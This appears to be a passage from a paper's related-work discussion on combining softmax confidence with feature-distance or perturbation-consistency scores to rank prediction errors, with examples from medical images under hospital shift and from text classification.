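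Medical images have received less attention in this work. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical image classification under shift in which no single score was best across all settings. A combination might therefore help, but the benchmark result does not show that it would. Jaeger and colleagues tested images from a new hospital but did not combine softmax and distance scores. Combinations were tested by Heng and Soh, and by Liang and colleagues, but not on hospital images. Fisch and colleagues applied a learned combination to lung scans from a new hospital, but they measured calibration, not ranking.

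For text, adding a feature distance helped only slightly. On product reviews, combining Δ-MDS with MSP lowered the AURC from 13.9% to 13.6%, although ordinary distances ranked the reviews poorly. The random forest of Kamath and colleagues improved results more on questions from mixed sources, but it used passage length and labelled errors instead of a feature distance.
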